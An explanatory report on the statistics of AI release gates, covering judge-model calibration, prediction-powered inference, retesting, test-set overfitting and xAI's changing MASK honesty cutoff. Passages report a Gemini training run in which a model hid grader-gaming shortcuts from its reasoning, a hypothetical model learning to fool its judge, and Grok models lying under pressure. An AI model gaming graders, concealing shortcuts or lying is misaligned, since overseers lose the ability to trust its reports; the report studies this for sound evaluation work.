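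One of their trials shows how a small labelled set can cause a false pass. The classifier was wrong on 41% of comments, above the 30% cutoff. In a labelled sample of only 25 comments, the judge flagged 53% of the cases that the classifier got right. To allow for that many false flags, the test set a high flag-rate cutoff, and the classifier passed. But the judge flagged just 45% of the large unlabelled set, which can't happen if it flags 53% of good cases and an even higher share of bad ones. If the flag rate is below the estimated false positive rate, a team should look for a mistake in its labelled set before accepting a pass.

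The 5% limit is only approximate when the numbers are small, because the calculation assumes a normal distribution. Feng and colleagues suggest using exact binomial bounds for rare failures. Their advice applies to the camera company's FPR estimate, which is based on 12 false flags.

### Extra failures in the labelled set

Feng and colleagues drew their labelled answers at random, but the camera company deliberately added failures to its set. The company can still estimate both error rates. It calculates the TPR from failing answers only and the FPR from good answers only, so the proportion of failures in the set doesn't affect either rate.

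This works only if the added answers are no easier or harder to judge than the ones in the test. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge treats failing answers the same way in the labelled set as in the test, and that the same is true of good answers. In a simulation where this assumption held, their corrected estimate stayed accurate when the two sets had different shares of failures, while three other ways of using the labels became biased.

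### When people alone would do better

The company has collected 500 human labels and 5,000 judge verdicts. It could instead have had people label 500 randomly chosen answers from the new version and passed it if no more than four failed. For a single release, this human-only test is better. It always passes a flawless assistant, while the judge-based test does so 53% of the time. It passes an assistant that fails 1% of the time in about 44% of cases, compared with 22% for the judge-based test.

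The judge is too inaccurate for such a rare fault. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge with an unlimited supply of test answers gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge is equally accurate on good and failing answers, and 2% of answers fail, it must be about 98.1% accurate to meet the condition. If half fail, about 85.4% is enough. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another comparison of answers.

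The judge-based test reduces human labelling only over several releases. If the company relies on people alone, they have to label 500 new answers for every version. With a judge, the company can reuse a large labelled set as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Over ten releases, people would label 5,000 answers under the human-only plan, compared with 4,100 for the larger of the two calibration sets above.

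If the company reuses an FPR estimate that is too high, the flag-rate cutoff will also be too high for every release that relies on it, so several releases in a row may pass when they should fail. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing calibration data between models by default and says evaluators should justify any sharing. Collecting 200 fresh labels from each new version would at least reveal a large change in the FPR.

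### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the TPR and FPR at all. People label a random sample of the new version's answers, and the company measures how much the judge's flag rate differs from the human failure rate on that sample. It then subtracts the difference from the flag rate on the large set:

estimate = flag rate on the large set − (flag rate on the sample − human failure rate on the sample)

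Suppose the judge flags 4.54% of the 5,000 answers and 4.6% of a random sample of 500 of them, while people find failures in 2.0% of the sample. The judge's rate in the sample is 2.6 percentage points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 2.6 points from 4.54% gives an estimated failure rate of 1.94% for all 5,000 answers.

The sample must be random. In the company's enriched set, people failed 20% of the answers and the judge flagged 18.4%, so the formula would add the 1.6-point difference to 4.54% and give 6.14% for an assistant whose true rate is 2%. Lee and colleagues found this bias in their simulation. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label, although newer versions of PPI allow this.

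A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight:

estimate = human failure rate on the sample + weight × (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the sample)

PPI++ gives the judge whatever weight makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets a low weight. A weight of 1 is ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for a random labelled sample and large numbers of answers, PPI is more precise than the correction based on TPR and FPR unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ with the best weight is more precise still under the same conditions. Their formulas give the following results for the camera company, with a true failure rate of 2%, 5,000 judged answers and 500 random labels.

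| Method | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Correction with TPR and FPR | 1.10 points |
| PPI | 0.86 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.63 points |
| PPI++ | 0.54 points |

Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone. It gives the judge a weight of about 0.32, and the judge's 5,000 verdicts are worth about 160 extra human labels. The gain is modest, but the verdicts cost very little.

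The differences were larger in Chen and colleagues' experiment with real data. Two judges predicted whether people would prefer Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, and those from the TPR and FPR correction were 76 to 96 points wide. The correction divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, so a small difference magnifies errors. These judges were poor, and their difference was only 14 to 46 points. In some cases, intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

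Feng and colleagues also found that PPI usually recognized good models more often than their own test did. They still prefer explicit error rates because a team can use them to see what is wrong with its judge. A company that learns its judge's false positive rate is 3% knows what to fix, whereas a PPI++ weight of 0.32 shows only that the judge isn't much help.

The camera company's choice depends mainly on where its labels come from. If it can label a random sample of each new version, PPI++ makes the best use of those labels. If most of its labels come from a stock of older answers with extra failures, it needs the correction that uses TPR and FPR, and many more than 400 good answers in that stock.

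### Prompts that resemble each other

All these calculations treat the test prompts as independent, but teams often produce a large prompt set by having a model reword a smaller one. If the set contains five versions of a question about a warranty, an assistant that misreads the warranty will probably get all five wrong, and those five failures provide little more evidence than one.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

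effective number of prompts = number of prompts / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If a model has no failures on 150 prompts, made from 30 questions in five wordings each, and the results are treated as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate. With a correlation of 0.5, the 150 prompts count as 50 independent ones, and the bound rises to 6%. With a correlation of 1, they count as 30, and the bound is 10%.

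The company can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because every result is the same. It can estimate it from an earlier, worse version, or avoid the problem by using one wording per question. If the 400 good answers in the labelled set came from 80 questions, correlation also makes the FPR even less certain than it looked.

### Answers that vary between runs

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the company might also ask each question several times. How much this helps depends on how the failures are spread across questions. A 2% failure rate could mean that every question has a 2% chance of a bad answer, or that 2% of questions always get one. Ten runs of 500 questions are as informative as 5,000 separate questions in the first case, but no more informative than a single run in the second.

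The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's introduction to it, *New Report*, explains that the two need different confidence intervals. The interval for the wider population is larger because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on similar questions in general. The camera company needs the wider interval because it cares about the questions customers will ask. Running each question more times can narrow that interval, but only by reducing the variation between answers to the same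 question.

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which of the two they are estimating and what they assume. They also demonstrate the generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates a difficulty for every question along with the language model's overall ability. On tests of 22 language models, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it required more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. On two reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83%. Compared with questions about whether an argument is logically valid, questions about data in a table produced results that varied less from run to run but more from question to question. A team with a fixed budget would therefore do better to add questions for the table task, and has more to gain from repeated runs for the logic task.

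*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses models of this type so that repeated answers to one prompt don't count as independent evidence. A release gate's results can also vary because the judge may give a different verdict when rerun. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore asks evaluators to say whether their intervals account for variation between judge runs as well as chance variation in the test and calibration sets.

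NIST doesn't offer a standard formula. The announcement leaves evaluators to choose a method based on the purpose of the test and the data. A separate NIST draft, open for public comment until March 31, 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations more broadly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's recommendations as voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analyzing and reporting the results.

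### Gates with many metrics

The camera company has good reasons to add cutoffs. It might want separate limits for the warranty, prices, compatibility, toxicity and needless refusals. But each added cutoff gives a good assistant another way to fail by chance.

A company might test an assistant on ten metrics, each with a cutoff of 2%, 500 prompts of its own and at most four allowed failures. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% on every metric passes any one of them 89% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all ten only 32% of the time. The company would then block the release about two times in three, even though the assistant's true failure rate is a quarter of the cutoff on every metric. With 2,000 prompts per metric and at most 29 failures, the same assistant would almost always pass all ten, and one with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all ten about 80%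 of the time. Metrics that share prompts or tend to fail together produce fewer false blocks, but the company would have to measure how closely they are related.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for multiple tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In this gate, dividing 5% by ten would make each metric harder to pass and block more good assistants. The extra metrics don't increase the risk of a false pass, because an assistant whose true rate on one metric is 2% or higher already has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric, and it must pass the others too.

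The correction is useful when the gate instead blocks a release only if the evidence shows that a metric is above its cutoff. With ten independent tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an assistant exactly at every cutoff would set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. Lowering the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% per test reduces this to about 5%, but the gate will then miss more real failures. Feng and colleagues also recommend the Bonferroni correction if a team must use the same labelled answers both to choose a judge and to run the test.

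*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* uses a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant. The study applies it to its main tests and treats the rest as exploratory. A company can similarly name its blocking metrics before the test and only track the others. For the same total number of answers, a good assistant is more likely to pass five blocking metrics with 1,000 prompts each than ten with 500 each.

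A team could also let an assistant fail one metric in ten. That would sharply cut false blocks, but the team would also release an assistant that performs well on nine metrics but regularly invents warranty terms.

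## Repairing and retesting until the model passes

The camera company tests a new version of its assistant on 1,000 questions and finds 25 unfaithful answers. The 2% cutoff allows 20, so the team delays the release. Two weeks later, the team finds 17 in a second test and releases the assistant. Whether customers are getting a better assistant depends on what the team did between the tests. There are five main possibilities, and each leaves a different trace in the company's records.

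| What the team did | Trace in the records |
|---|---|
| Repaired the cause | A change to the instructions, search step or model, with a stated reason, and fewer failures on new questions of the same kind |
| Ran the same version again | Two results for one version number, or a missing result |
| Tested several versions and kept the best | Several version numbers tested within days, only one of which appears in the release report |
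| Trained on the test questions or against the judge | Test questions in the training data or instructions, or the judge's name in the training settings; much better results on old questions than on new ones |
| Changed the criteria or a cutoff | An edited criteria or settings file, and new verdicts on old answers |

A team can easily do several of these at once without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose 15 of the 25 failures were wrong answers about the warranty, caused by the search step fetching an outdated page. The team replaces the page, which also corrects answers to warranty questions that were never in the test. The other ten failures have nothing in common, so an engineer adds ten sentences to the assistant's instructions, each answering one of the failed questions.

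The assistant now has no failures on the same 1,000 questions, but it still fails on about 1% of new ones because each of the ten added sentences helps only with the question it was written for. The warranty repair did lower the failure rate enough to bring the assistant under the cutoff. But applying the rule of three to the clean retest would give an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true failure rate.

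### Running the same version again

If every verdict is correct and the assistant's true failure rate is 2.5%, it will average 25 failures on 1,000 fresh questions. The count will typically vary by about five in either direction, and about 18% of the time it will be 20 or lower, which is a pass. If the team changes nothing and retests on fresh questions each time, its chance of at least one pass in k tries is 1 − 0.82ᵏ.

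| Tries | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 86% |

Teams often have a decent reason for a rerun, such as a slow search server or a few questions that looked unfair, but nobody looks for these problems after a pass. Rerunning the test only after a failure helps good assistants. One with a true failure rate of 1.5% fails this gate about 8% of the time, but would fail twice in a row less than 1% of the time. However, one permitted rerun also nearly doubles the chance of a false pass for the assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5%.

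The company can avoid this by counting the answers from every run. If it decides in advance on five runs and allows 100 failures across all 5,000 answers, the assistant with a 2.5% failure rate passes only about 1% of the time. The extra runs then make the decision more accurate. The company has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because a team that can stop whenever the overall failure rate dips below 2% has a better chance of passing by luck.

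When all five runs use the same 1,000 questions, the chance of at least one pass depends on how much the assistant's answers vary. If it always answers a question the same way, all five runs give the same result and the chance stays at 18%. If every question has a 2.5% chance of a bad answer each time, the runs are independent and the chance is 63%, as with fresh questions. If half of the failures come from questions that always fail and half from chance variation, the chance is about 45%.

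Fresh questions give a team that reruns the test without changing the model more chances to pass by luck. Fresh questions are still the better choice after a repair, because the team may have tailored the repair to the old ones.

### Choosing the best of several versions

A team might instead write ten versions of the assistant's instructions, test each on 1,000 questions and release the one with the fewest failures. If all ten have a true failure rate of 2.5%, there is an 86% chance that at least one will pass, the same as with ten reruns.

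Usually the versions do differ a little. Suppose their true failure rates average 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. In a test of this size, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The best of the ten will typically score about 1.6%, but its true rate will be about 2.3%. Choosing it was sensible, since it is probably better than average, but only about a quarter of its apparent lead over the average is real, and it should have failed the gate.

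The best-documented case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models publicly by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

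To see how much a developer could gain this way, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance, but a developer who could hide the lower score would have moved up four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

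Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so outsiders can't say how much Meta gained from testing them. The Arena also measures which answers people prefer and has no cutoff for release. Still, the four-place gap between two identical submissions is hard to dismiss, and choosing the best of several test results would bias a failure rate in the same way.

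Singh and colleagues accept that developers commonly end up with several good candidates and have to pick one. A company with a release gate can pick by any method, as long as it then tests the chosen version on questions that played no part in the choice. For the ten versions of the assistant, that means asking 1,000 more questions, a small addition to the 10,000 answers already collected.

### How a test set wears out

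Statisticians have studied what happens when people keep consulting the same test and adjusting their work to the results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label of +1 or −1. They used half the records for training and kept the other half, the holdout, for testing. Because the labels were random, no method could predict them correctly more than 50% of the time.

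The simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed to correlate with the label. As a precaution, the analyst kept only those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in both the training half and the holdout half of the data, then combined the 500 strongest into a single predictor. The predictor was right more than 63% of the time on both halves but did no better than guessing on new records.

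The precaution caused the problem because each of the 500 numbers had passed it partly by happening to match the labels in the holdout, and combining the numbers added up those chance matches. The same can happen to a team that tries forty rewordings of its assistant's instructions on one set of questions and combines the twenty that seemed to help. Even if the team never trains on the questions, it has used them to choose the instructions.

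Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout. It compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst gets only a confirmation. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

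The method doesn't transfer easily to a 2% cutoff. In the simulation, "close" meant within about 4 percentage points on a holdout of 10,000 records. A gate that can't distinguish 2% from 6% is no use to the camera company. A finer tolerance needs far more questions, because the achievable precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked on a simpler version of the problem. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, showed entrants a score after every submission. Blum and Hardt described how to exploit this when the hidden answers are yes or no:

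1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that scored better than 50%.
3. Take a majority vote of those sets for every question.

The vote scores well on the questions behind the public score and no better than a coin toss on any others. Their Ladder algorithm makes this much harder. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With k submissions and n test questions, the possible error grows as follows:

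- ordinary leaderboard: at least in proportion to √(k/n)
- Ladder: at most roughly in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.4. The Ladder still leaks some information about the hidden answers with every new best score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits this leak and can badly overfit the leaderboard when the test is small.

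These are worst cases, and people who aren't trying to cheat may do little damage. Blum and Hardt also examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The public scores used 3,600 test items and the final ranking used another 8,400. The public scores were slightly worse than the final ones, by an amount that chance could explain, whereas overfitting to the public items would have made them better. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own.

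The photo contest is less reassuring for teams whose engineers read every failed answer than for teams that see only a total score after each repair. Most teams do read the failed answers, and a list of failed questions gives them much more information than a score.

### When the test becomes a training signal

An AI laboratory can go further than the camera company and train the model on the test itself. Under the Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, a provider may optimize its model with its bank of risky test questions and then retest it. The clause doesn't require separate questions for the retest. This is sensible advice for improving a model, but a provider that reuses its questions this way will get an inflated score. The regulator's own tests before release partly make up for this, as long as their questions don't leak.

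Training a model on questions similar to a test's is different from training it on the test questions themselves. Singh and colleagues trained a model on three data mixtures, in which 0%, 30% and 70% of the data came from Chatbot Arena conversations. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The model gained little on other tasks. This is a real improvement if customers ask the sort of questions that Arena users ask, but otherwise the test no longer represents those customers.

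Developers can also use the judge's ratings to train the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge the severity of undesirable behavior during training and lowering Grok's reward accordingly. Some behaviors improved on later tests. On MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4.20 had a dishonesty rate of 27%, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Results for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, were mixed.

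| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a factual answer after the user suggests a wrong one | 7% | 4% |
| Answers differently depending on the user's stated belief | 36% | 35% |
| Goes along with misuse when the operator's instructions encourage it | 16% | 32% |

The first two rows both show results from sycophancy tests, but only the first clearly improved. The penalty may have taught the model to resist only one kind of pressure, or the second test may be harder to improve on. xAI doesn't disclose whether the judge used in training also graded any of these tests.

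The last row shows that a repair can have side effects. xAI attributes the rise in misuse to better instruction-following, which it also considers a possible reason for the improvement in honesty. A team that retested only honesty would have seen the improvement and missed the rise in misuse. After any repair, the company has to rerun every blocking evaluation, including the ones the previous version passed.

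*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a misleading improvement during a training run at Google. The run penalized a model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming its grader instead of solving the task, but the penalty also accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

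Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so basing the penalty on the reasoning probably made the model mention them less.

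A gate that searched the model's reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have recorded a 61% improvement while the behavior got worse. This result comes from one small run with one comparison, and most release gates judge answers rather than reasoning. But the same thing could happen wherever passing the test is easier than fixing the fault.

For example, suppose the camera company's supplier offers to train a model against the company's judge, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. The supplier starts from an assistant with a failure rate of 4%, so the judge catches failures amounting to 3.2% of all answers and misses the other 0.8%. Training removes half of the failures that the judge catches. In the other half, the model learns to phrase the unsupported claims so that the judge passes them, for instance by citing a help page that doesn't contain them.

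The true failure rate is now 0.8% + 1.6%, or 2.4%, still over the cutoff. But the judge no longer catches any failures, and the 2.9% of answers it flags are all false alarms. Correcting that flag rate with the judge's old TPR of 80% and FPR of 3% gives a failure rate of about zero. Rerunning the judge on the stored calibration set won't reveal the problem, because neither the judge nor those answers have changed. The company would need people to label answers from the new version.

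### Changing what counts as a failure

The team could also leave the assistant unchanged and look again at the 25 failures. Six of them are answers that are true but not quite supported, like the iPhone 15 answer. If the company decides such answers are acceptable, the count drops to 19 and the assistant passes.

That may well be the right decision. As the users of EvalGen found, people often discover their criteria by grading, and everyone reads the answers closely after a failed gate. But the company should worry that the question came up only after a failure. To keep the result from driving the decision, it can mix the disputed answers with similar ones that passed and give them to someone who hasn't seen the total. Whatever that person decides, the company should apply the new criteria to all 1,000 answers and to the version that customers are using now. If the live version's failure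 rate drops just as much, the new version compares no better with it than before.

Raising the cutoff from 2% to 2.5% is simpler but much harder to justify. If the 2% came from a cost calculation, one of the inputs should have changed, such as the savings per answer or the damage per failure. Outsiders can at least object to a public change, as with xAI's changes to its published honesty test. Inside a company, an edit to a settings file may go unnoticed unless the testing system records the old and new values.

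### Why teams should still try again

Second attempts are still reasonable, because a gate exists to find faults so that someone fixes them. A company that treated every retest as suspect would teach its engineers to test late and as little as possible. A model whose repair worked is also much more likely to pass than an unrepaired one that is tested again. An assistant whose failure rate has dropped from 2.5% to 1% will pass the gate of 20 in 1,000 more than 99% of the time.

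A pass after a repair is stronger evidence that the repair worked when the team's repairs work more often. Suppose half of them cut the failure rate to 1% and half do nothing. About 85% of the versions that pass on fresh questions will then have a repair that worked. If only one repair in ten works, the figure is 38%, so most of the passes are luck. A team is probably closer to the first case if it can explain what caused the failures and show that the fix also works on new questions about the same subject.

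### Defenses and what they cost

The usual protection is a held-out set, which consists of test questions kept from the people and processes that develop the model. The camera company could give its engineers 1,000 questions to work with freely, while the support department keeps another 1,000 private and reports only whether the assistant passed.

Dwork and colleagues' theory explains why reporting only pass or fail works so well. Suppose a hidden test wrongly passes an assistant at or above the cutoff at most 5% of the time, and the team stops at its first pass. Before its fifth attempt, the team has learned from the test only that the first four versions failed. Those four failures would have led it to build the same fifth version whichever questions were in the set, so the chance of a false pass on that attempt is still at most 5%. The chance of a false pass across all five attempts is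 therefore at most 25%, even though the questions never change.

The risk provably grows at most in proportion to the number of different histories of results the team could have seen. If the team sees only whether each attempt passed, and every attempt before the last one failed, there is only one possible history. If the team sees the number of failing answers instead, four attempts on 1,000 questions have about a trillion possible histories, which makes the guarantee worthless.

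Because the test questions are secret, the engineers can't learn from a failed test what to fix. They have to find the fault again with their own questions, which may take weeks if it is rare. The company could release the failed questions to them, but those questions then become part of the engineers' set and the support department has to write new ones. A company of twelve people may also have nobody who can plausibly keep the questions secret from the engineers.

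Fresh questions for every attempt avoid the secrecy problem, and the company can take them from real customer conversations once the assistant is live. They take more work to prepare, and each new set may be a little easier or harder than the last. Running the repaired and unrepaired versions on both the old and new sets shows whether the difficulty has changed and whether the repairs work beyond the old questions. If the repaired version fails 5 of the 1,000 old questions and 19 of the 1,000 new ones, while the unrepaired version fails equally often on both, the team has fitted its repairs to the old set.

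A second judge helps show whether the model has only learned to satisfy the first. It should have no role in training or in revising the instructions, and should preferably come from another supplier. If the first judge's flags fall sharply while the second's barely change, the company should have people read the answers on which the two differ. The second judge needs its own calibration set, or at least its own run on the existing one. Because both judges can miss the same failures, the company can also have people label an occasional random sample, which costs more but doesn't depend on either judge.

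The company can also limit attempts. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena cap the number of private versions a developer may test at once, for example at three, and permanently publish every score. A cap is easy to state, but a team that has used up its attempts can easily get around it by renaming the project. Under a cap, a team with a convincing repair also gets no more attempts than one that is guessing.

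Setting a stricter cutoff for each later attempt is more flexible because the team can retest as many times as it needs. Suppose the company wants to keep the total risk of a false pass below 5%. It can allow a 2.5% risk on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much again on each one after that. With 1,000 questions per attempt, the number of failures allowed happens to drop by one each time.

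| Attempt | Risk of a false pass allowed | Failures allowed in 1,000 | Chance that an assistant with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 10 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 9 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 7 | 22% |

These limits work with fresh questions, and also with a reused hidden set if the team learns only whether the assistant passed or failed. Their drawback, shown in the last column, is that an assistant that needs four attempts to get down to 1% will probably fail the fifth test, even though the team has done what the company asked. With 4,000 questions per attempt, it would pass that test about 99% of the time. The company could instead restart the count of attempts after a major repair, but then someone has to decide which repairs are major.

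All of these rules depend on knowing how many attempts there were, so the company needs a log of every run. The testing system should create each entry automatically, before the result is known, because people forget the runs they abandoned halfway. Each entry needs the assistant's version, the question set, the judge and its instructions, the criteria, both cutoffs, the result, and what changed since the previous run. Engineers will also run hundreds of informal tests, which shouldn't count against them, so the team can declare beforehand which runs are attempts at the gate. The informal runs must not use the held-out questions.

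An engineer can set up a log like this in perhaps a day or two, and it takes almost no work to maintain. Reviewers of the release can see whether the 17 failures came from the second run or the ninth, and which questions the model failed. They can also recount the stored answers under the original criteria.

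## One published cutoff from adoption to removal: xAI's honesty test

Companies usually change their criteria and cutoffs in private. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and developer of the Grok models, made several such changes in public documents. In August 2025 it published a release cutoff of 50% for dishonesty. Over the next eleven months it released models both above and below the cutoff, changed the test and dropped the cutoff.

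### How the test counts lies

The test is MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025. It has 1,000 questions and checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Put the model in a situation where lying would be useful, and record its answer.
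2. Ask about the same matter in a separate conversation without that pressure, to find out what the model believes.
3. Check whether the answer and the belief agree.

Suppose the instructions in step 1 make the model a sales agent for a company that advertises its tea as a cure for diabetes. A customer asks whether the tea works, and the model answers yes. In the neutral conversation, it answers that no tea cures diabetes, so its answer to the customer counts as a lie. If it had answered yes both times, it would have been wrong but honest, because the test compares its answer with its belief, not with the facts.

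A judge model reads the replies and decides which position, if any, each one takes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the tested model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A reply doesn't count as a lie if it avoids the question, or if the model's answers to neutral prompts vary, because the model then has no settled belief to contradict.

Questions that the model dodges or has no settled belief about still count in the total, which can make the rate misleading. A model might lie on 250 questions, tell the truth on 250, dodge 200 and have no settled belief on the other 300. Its dishonesty rate would be 25%, even though it lied half the time when it had a belief and took a position. A model can therefore lower its rate by answering fewer questions.

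### The cutoff and the first models it covered

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that it had no system card, the safety report that is standard in the industry. The card xAI later published carries the date August 20, as does the company's *Risk Management Framework*. In that framework, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK a condition of deployment. Grok 4's rate was 43%, so the cutoff arrived together with a passing result for a model that customers had already been using for weeks. xAI didn't explain why it chose 50%.

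The framework also allowed for exceptions to its cutoffs. xAI called it "conceivable" that the expected benefits of some kinds of release would outweigh the risks a benchmark had revealed. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might release only to trusted defenders.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) followed six days later. This model, designed for writing software, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and xAI released it anyway. The company thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training teaches the model to answer any request that doesn't clearly aim at something prohibited. It didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and concluded that the result did not currently "pose serious concerns." The card mentions neither the cutoff nor the clause about benefits. It does mention that people can use the model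 for general chat, which was xAI's reason for giving it most of the same tests as Grok 4.

The argument about coding did not apply to xAI's next model, which was general-purpose. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% in the mode that reasons before answering and 63% in the mode that doesn't. xAI also tried adding three sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. These sentences told the model to answer factual questions truthfully and to correct false information it was asked to present. With them, the rates fell to 21% and 54%.

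The card is inconsistent about whether customers got such an instruction. One passage describes it as a safeguard in Grok 4 Fast, but according to the passage with the results, the deployed system prompt had none. xAI recommended that developers who particularly needed truthfulness add the instruction themselves and keep reasoning on. Without reasoning, the model was over the cutoff with or without the instruction.

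xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, gives dishonesty rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without. xAI had trained this model to be honest and reported that the training reduced lying. It presumably meant compared with the same model before the training, since both rates are higher than Grok 4's 43%.

Both modes passed, but the 49% rate with reasoning on was very close to the cutoff. If the 1,000 questions are a sample of similar situations, the 95% upper bound on that failure rate is just under 52%. xAI's framework did not require 95% confidence that the rate was below the cutoff. Such a requirement would have allowed at most 473 lies, and Grok 4.1 told about 490 with reasoning on.

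At the end of December, the company replaced the document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, written to comply with a new California law. xAI (2025) kept the 50% cutoff word for word, along with the clause about benefits. It added no exemption for coding models, although such an exemption would have covered the company's most obvious departure from the rule.

### A different test, then no cutoff

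In April 2026, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 27% for Grok 4.20, using a "modified version" of MASK. The card doesn't describe the modification. The result covers only the model's single-agent mode. xAI gave no result for its other mode, in which several agents cooperate, because MASK replaces the system prompts that tell each agent what to do. The December framework contained no exception for systems that the test doesn't fit.

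The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 doesn't mention MASK and contains no numeric cutoff. xAI (2026) still requires evaluations before public release. It also adds risk tiers and safety margins, using terms from the EU's Code of Practice, but publishes no values for them. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence," including how reliable the tests were. The framework also drops the exception to the cutoff that let benefits outweigh a benchmark result.

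Eight days later the company launched Grok 4.5 under the name SpaceXAI, which xAI now also uses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the model as more a tool for coding and agentic work than a consumer chatbot. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published after the launch, reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a test called MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. SpaceXAI treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result," so the company now tracks honesty but no longer uses it to block a release. A later edition of the card keeps both the figure and the wording.

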